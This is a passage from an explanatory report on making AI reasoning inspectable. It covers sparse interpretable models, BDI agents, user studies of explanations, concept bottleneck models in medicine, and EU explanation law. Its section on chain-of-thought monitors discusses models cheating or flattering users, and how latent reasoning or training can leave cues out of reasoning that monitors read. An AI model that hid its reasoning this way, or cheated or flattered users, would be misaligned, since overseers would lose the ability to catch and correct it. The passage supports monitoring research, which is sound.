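Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. But training and running the sparse models took 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. Better software might reduce this, but neural network hardware is designed to multiply full blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros barely speed it up. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

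Gao and colleagues also spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, tests single weights instead of whole circuits and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This finding makes sparse models more informative, but it does not reduce the compute needed to train them.

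Gao and colleagues suggest that developers could save resources by training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one only on a narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as deception. In early experiments, they connected a sparse model to an ordinary one and changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark. Translating this change into the ordinary model made that model much more likely to write the other mark. This approach would keep the capable model in use, but the sparse one would be a post-hoc explanation of it.

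### The labour of writing rules

BDI agents and planners require mostly human work and little computing power. Agiollo and Omicini note that in most BDI systems, programmers write the plans in advance. The evidence on how much work this takes is mostly indirect. Researchers often have a model generate the plans instead, which suggests that they see writing them as a serious limitation. Agiollo and Omicini also repeat a complaint that many developers of language-model agents ignore explicit beliefs and intentions because they can get a working agent faster without them.

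Writing a new BDI plan is quick and modular, as supporters say, because a programmer can add it without rewriting the rest. But checking it takes longer as the library grows. A library of 30 plans has 435 pairs that might conflict, and one of 60 plans has 1,770. A programmer can rule out many pairs at a glance, but missing a conflict among the rest could send the warehouse robot into an occupied aisle.

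More labour does not help with tasks that nobody knows how to formalise. Agiollo and Omicini give perception as the main example. People can recognise someone crouching behind a pallet but cannot write the rule for doing so in terms of pixels. Many language tasks are similar. A program can check that a reply to an angry customer includes the order number and offers a refund within the permitted limit, but not that it is tactful. A designer must either hand such judgments to an opaque network or leave the task out.

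Language models now write much of the reason structure, from plans and planning files to the concept labels in Guide Labs' Atlas. This makes the structure less work to build, but developers still have to check it. If they skip the checking, they save more work but the displayed reasons become less trustworthy.

### The monitorability tax

Unlike the other structures, written reasoning currently makes language models more capable. A transformer that writes down intermediate results can perform more sequential steps than its opaque serial depth would otherwise allow.

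Text is also convenient for training. Books and websites contain many worked solutions for a model to imitate, and computers can process the words of each solution in parallel because they are all known in advance. In a latent loop, each pass needs the numbers from the previous one, so the passes have to run in sequence, and nobody can supply the correct intermediate numbers. Choosing a word may also stop small errors from building up, as rounding does.

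A token of text can carry far less information than a hidden state. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored with 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. A network may not be able to use most of that capacity, but reasoning in hidden states instead of text could let it keep several possibilities open at once and skip words that only make a sentence grammatical.

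Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer, and a latent model of the same size could do the reasoning in 250 passes. Reasoning in text would bring the total to 1,100 passes instead of 350, or about three times the computation. Researchers at OpenAI have used the term "monitorability tax" for what developers give up to keep a model's reasoning informative. Here, the tax would be the extra 750 passes.

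Developers can give up some capability or efficiency to keep a model's reasoning inspectable without changing its architecture. They can leave written reasoning out of the scoring during training, even though light penalties on it made OpenAI's models more capable in 2025. They can also let a model write more than it needs to reach the answer. Some of this extra length seems avoidable, since Anwar and colleagues' method recovered part of the quality lost to shortening while keeping most of the reduction in length.

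Keeping a model's reasoning in text is probably only a small disadvantage while text remains the best way for models to reason at length. The disadvantage would grow if latent reasoning became more efficient, and the looped design that GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses may be an early sign of this. A developer that kept its models reasoning in text would then pay more for every answer, whereas most of the cost of a concept library or a set of rules is upfront.

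## What overseers gain from inspectable reasons

Whether a reason structure is worth having depends on what people can do with it. A supervisor who reads the warehouse robot's log might be able to predict its next move, notice and correct a false belief, or learn when to leave the robot alone. Or the supervisor might only feel better informed. Many studies measure only that feeling, by asking people how much they trust or understand a system.

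### Reading a BDI agent's reasons

Winikoff tested explanations drawn from goal-plan trees on people recruited online. He kept 104 of 161 responses after removing people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones, and a third saw none. For example, when the robot mixed the batter by hand, the full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and had no mixer. The contrastive explanation was only that it had no mixer.

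With contrastive explanations, median trust on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone. With full explanations, it was between 3.0 and 3.2 for both. Winikoff doesn't give standardised effect sizes, but the gap of about half a point is noticeable and was statistically significant for both systems. With no explanation, median trust was in between, at 3.33 and 3.5, and did not differ significantly from that of either other group.

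Winikoff also asked participants whether the system had done what it should. In two of the six scenarios, people who saw full explanations were less confident of this than people who saw none. Contrastive explanations did better than full ones in two other scenarios, but they were not significantly better than no explanation in any of the six.

People also did not always prefer the shorter, contrastive explanations. They preferred them in two scenarios, preferred full explanations in two, and had no clear preference in the rest. In one scenario, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and its contrastive explanation was "I have a spatula". That explains why it didn't toss the pancake, but Winikoff suspects that few participants had expected it to. The full explanation included the more useful fact that the first side was ready.

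Winikoff suggests that full explanations may lower trust because they are too long or complex. A mismatch in the drone's explanations may also have lowered trust. In two scenarios, the full explanation, as published, cited a task of guiding a first responder, although the drone had agreed to deliver supplies. Anyone who noticed had a good reason to trust the drone less. The mismatch can't explain the drop in confidence, which happened in other scenarios.

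The robot and the drone behaved sensibly throughout, so the experiment could not test whether explanations help people catch errors. If the robot had been about to burn the pancake, an explanation that made people less confident would have been useful.

People may also want explanations only some of the time. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) surveyed 33 students and academics about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things. For instance, when asked to load cups into the dishwasher, it went to the dishwasher first and left the cups on the table. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3, which would raise a 50% chance to about 77%.

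Participants rated a robot's explanations of its actions from 1 to 5 for usefulness. Explanations that gave only the circumstances that mattered to the action scored highest, averaging 4.38. A long list of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88, and a list of its intentions scored 3.34. Stating the overall goal scored 1.59, presumably because the user had set it.

Wang and colleagues turned these answers into a program that explains an action only when it isn't on a list of actions the user would expect next. The program then adds the action to the list, so it doesn't explain the same sequence twice. This should make the robot less annoying, but it would serve a safety supervisor poorly. If a robot has driven into a hundred empty aisles and then drives into an occupied one, it does nothing surprising until it is too late. For mistakes like that, a proof about the agent's program or an alarm on its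 beliefs is more useful than an explanation on demand.

### Lay people working with concept models

Early experiments on concept explanations were small or tested something slightly different. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which such explanations improved people's play in two games. The study had 15 participants per group, and they could not correct the concepts. The paper also cites research in which concepts helped people predict a model's output. But *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which concepts helped less with prediction than other explanations did.

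Bogani and colleagues ran the largest test so far, with 705 participants in two experiments. In one, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the model's six concepts included time pressure and a request to reply. In the other, people told apart two species of sparrow using concepts such as a striped chest. Everyone who had the model's help saw ten items, of which it got eight right. The figures below are the percentages of correct final answers:

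| Help from the model | Emails | Birds | Birds the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% | 89% |

People who saw concepts did better than people without help, and slightly better than the model's 80%. But they didn't do significantly better overall than people who saw only the answer, in either experiment. The benefit was clearest on emails that the model misjudged, where people who saw fixed concepts got 68% right, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

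Fixed concepts do not seem to have protected people in the same way with birds. Judging by the overall figures, when the model got a bird wrong, people were right about 69% of the time without help, only about 50% with fixed concepts, and 60% with concepts they could change. These differences were not statistically significant, but they suggest that a plausible list of concepts can also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

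Over a third of the people who could change concepts never did. The group as a whole changed 33% of the wrong concepts for birds and 22% for emails, and far fewer of the correct ones, so they noticed some real errors but left most in place. Simulations that replace every wrong concept with the right one assume that users correct far more errors than these people did.

Leaving out people who never changed a concept raised accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer. The remaining users may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. They think correction works best when a task is unfamiliar and the concepts are easy to see. They had checked by hand that every concept was visible in the bird photographs, which avoids the worst problem with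 that dataset's labels but makes the test easier than ordinary use.

Active users also rated the model lower on whether it could outperform a novice. The lower rating may be healthy, since these users had seen the model's mistakes firsthand, but it would count as a failure in a survey where higher trust was the measure of success.

### Doctors and the limits of correction

Furby and colleagues gave 12 dermatology doctors and trainees a concept bottleneck model that diagnosed skin lesions from 22 clinical features, or concepts. Each participant diagnosed ten images. They could recognise the concepts, and seven of them made 93 changes in total, which generally made the concepts more accurate. But the model did not weigh the concepts as a doctor would. Only 14 of the changes altered its diagnosis, and its diagnoses did not become more accurate overall.

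The doctors were right 78.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the model on the same images. No group of doctors worked without the model, so we can't tell whether it helped. Doctors who changed concepts were hardly more accurate (78.6%) than those who did not (78.0%).

Furby and colleagues also looked for over-reliance. When doctors left the concepts alone, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis in 82% of cases, more often than the model was right. When they changed a concept, they agreed in 66%. The researchers conclude that making corrections helps people trust a model about as much as it deserves. But the disagreement could easily have come first, because a doctor who already disagrees with a diagnosis has more reason to change concepts.

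The possible gain from perfect correction varies widely. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) simulates a clinician who fixes every wrong concept in a cancer-imaging model. The measure is AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random case with the disease above a random case without it. Perfect correction raised AUC by only 0.011 for masses, but by 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for nodules. A real clinician would have to find the errors first.

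Showing experts an AI's concepts without asking for corrections may help them a little. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with only an AI's answer, and later diagnosed the same images with the features and regions behind the answer as well. Their average accuracy, weighting melanomas and harmless moles equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The standardised effect was small (0.29), and 34 dermatologists improved while 20 got worse.

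All the doctors saw the explanations second, so having already seen the images may have contributed to the results. The system was also not a strict bottleneck, because Chanda and colleagues had added an output layer, trained partly on images without labelled features, to improve its diagnoses. The features shown to the doctors may therefore not have determined the diagnosis, and the study gives no evidence that doctors would benefit less from a good post-hoc explanation.

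Such a comparison would be valuable, but the existing ones are tiny. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes three studies of prostate scans. In two, with ten radiologists each, methods that highlight influential parts of the image received poor ratings and did not improve detection. In the third, seven radiologists who used interactive concepts reported better understanding and trust and scored scans more accurately. The studies differed in too many ways to attribute the better results to the concepts alone.

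### Following advice that is wrong

Wrong advice from an AI can reduce people's accuracy more than correct advice improves it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3% when an AI gave them correct advice and fell by 7% when it gave them wrong advice. An explanation is most valuable if it helps people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

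In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 101 radiologists and 20 real cases. Some radiologists worked alone, while the others received advice from GPT-4 as a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis. The list of five did not significantly improve accuracy.

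Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures for how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's don't fully support this:

| Advice | When the model was wrong | When the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 25.0% to 30.6% | 81.2% to 90.1% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 63.3% to 80.0% | 75.0% to 87.7% |
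| Diagnosis with reasoning | 30.4% | 90.8% to 94.0% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists were far less likely to repeat a wrong diagnosis when shown the model's reasoning than when shown the list of five, but no less likely than when shown only a diagnosis. Reasoning had an advantage over the diagnosis alone because radiologists accepted correct diagnoses more often and because the model was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 75% when it didn't. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model did equally well in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect, though this also removed many cases where reasoning could have helped.

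When the model's diagnosis was right, radiologists accepted it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94.0% if it was faulty. They may have recognised the right answer on their own, but they do not seem to have judged it by checking the steps. They also rated all three kinds of advice as similarly helpful, even though one improved their accuracy and another did not. The model alone outperformed every group, so an overseer whose only job was to get the most diagnoses right would have done best in this experiment by not overruling it, whether or not it gave reasons.

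### Machines that read the reasons

People can't read everything that AI agents write, so developers use other models as monitors. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares monitors that read a model's chain of thought with monitors that see only its actions and final outputs. It uses 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- Researchers change something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that this altered its behaviour.
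- Researchers set a problem with only a few possible methods, and test whether the monitor can tell which one the model used.
- Researchers measure a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated, and test whether the monitor can predict it.

Monitors that read the reasoning did much better in almost every setting. They also gained more from extra computation, which matters if a weaker, trusted model has to watch a stronger one. The main exception was a test of whether models shape their answers to please the user, where the reasoning revealed very little.

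A monitor can also ask the model afterwards whether it used the hint or did anything suspicious. This helped, mainly because the monitor could read the chain of thought behind the model's reply, which was more informative than the reply alone. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computation.

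The main score, g-mean², multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases that it lets through, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. A monitor with a high score can still create a lot of work for people. Suppose the warehouse robot makes 10,000 decisions a day, ten of them unsafe, and a monitor catches 90% of the unsafe ones and clears 95% of the rest. It scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, catching nine of the ten unsafe decisions but raising about 500 false alarms. A supervisor can review these alarms faster if each one points to a sentence such as "the order is late, so I will not wait for the second camera reading".

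More recent research suggests that the gap between the two kinds of monitor can grow when models do more computation without writing it out. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tests models that repeat some of their layers. Monitors that saw only the final answer again did much worse than the others, and on some tasks their performance also fell more as a small model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, repeated its layers more often. In selected examples, the model's final answers became shorter and stopped mentioning the cue that had influenced it, although its chain of thought still did.

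Monitors that read a model's reasoning miss whatever that reasoning leaves out, such as the patient's sex in the thyroid experiment, and training can make it leave out more. Reading the reasons is a large advantage over watching behaviour alone, but a developer can lose that advantage without noticing.

### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

April, the rejected job applicant, has no access to the hiring system's logs and can't correct its concepts. The law largely determines what she can find out. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them.

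The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, clarified this right in February 2025. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The judgment, as quoted by the data-protection blog datenschutz notizen, requires an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so handing over the algorithm isn't enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to challenge the decision.

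The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Herbert makes the final choice, but April could argue that the ranking is itself an automated decision if Herbert nearly always follows it. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that in a 2023 case the Court treated a credit score this way if another company "draws strongly" on it.

The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect. Its Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even when a human decides based on the system's output. This right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. An amendment in July 2026 delayed many of the Act's duties for such systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*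 (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 and says the delay applies to Chapter III, sections 1 to 3. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but the rules that define a high-risk system are in one of the delayed sections, so it is unclear whether April could rely on Article 86 before that date.

Neither law requires a system to be inspectable by construction. The Court even accepted that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if the data about them had been different. A company can find this out for an opaque network by changing the data and running the network again. The answer would be accurate for the changes the company tried but, as with the bribe in April's case, might not show what counted against her.

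Built-in reasons have a clearer advantage when an explanation must describe what was "actually applied". A company that fits a simple model to an opaque one and explains the simple model may describe principles that the opaque model didn't follow. A short list of rules that determines the decision is both the procedure and its explanation. A concept bottleneck falls between the two, because leakage can make its named concepts a misleading account of what affected the decision. A BDI agent's log would be accurate but could easily be too long to meet the requirement to be concise. A rejected customer wants to know why the company refused the contract instead of granting it, so a contrastive answer would meet both the customer's need and the legal requirement better than a full one.

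Companies may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. They must then inform an authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). A judge could compare a short set of rules directly with the customer's file, but would probably need an expert to establish which principles an opaque network had applied.
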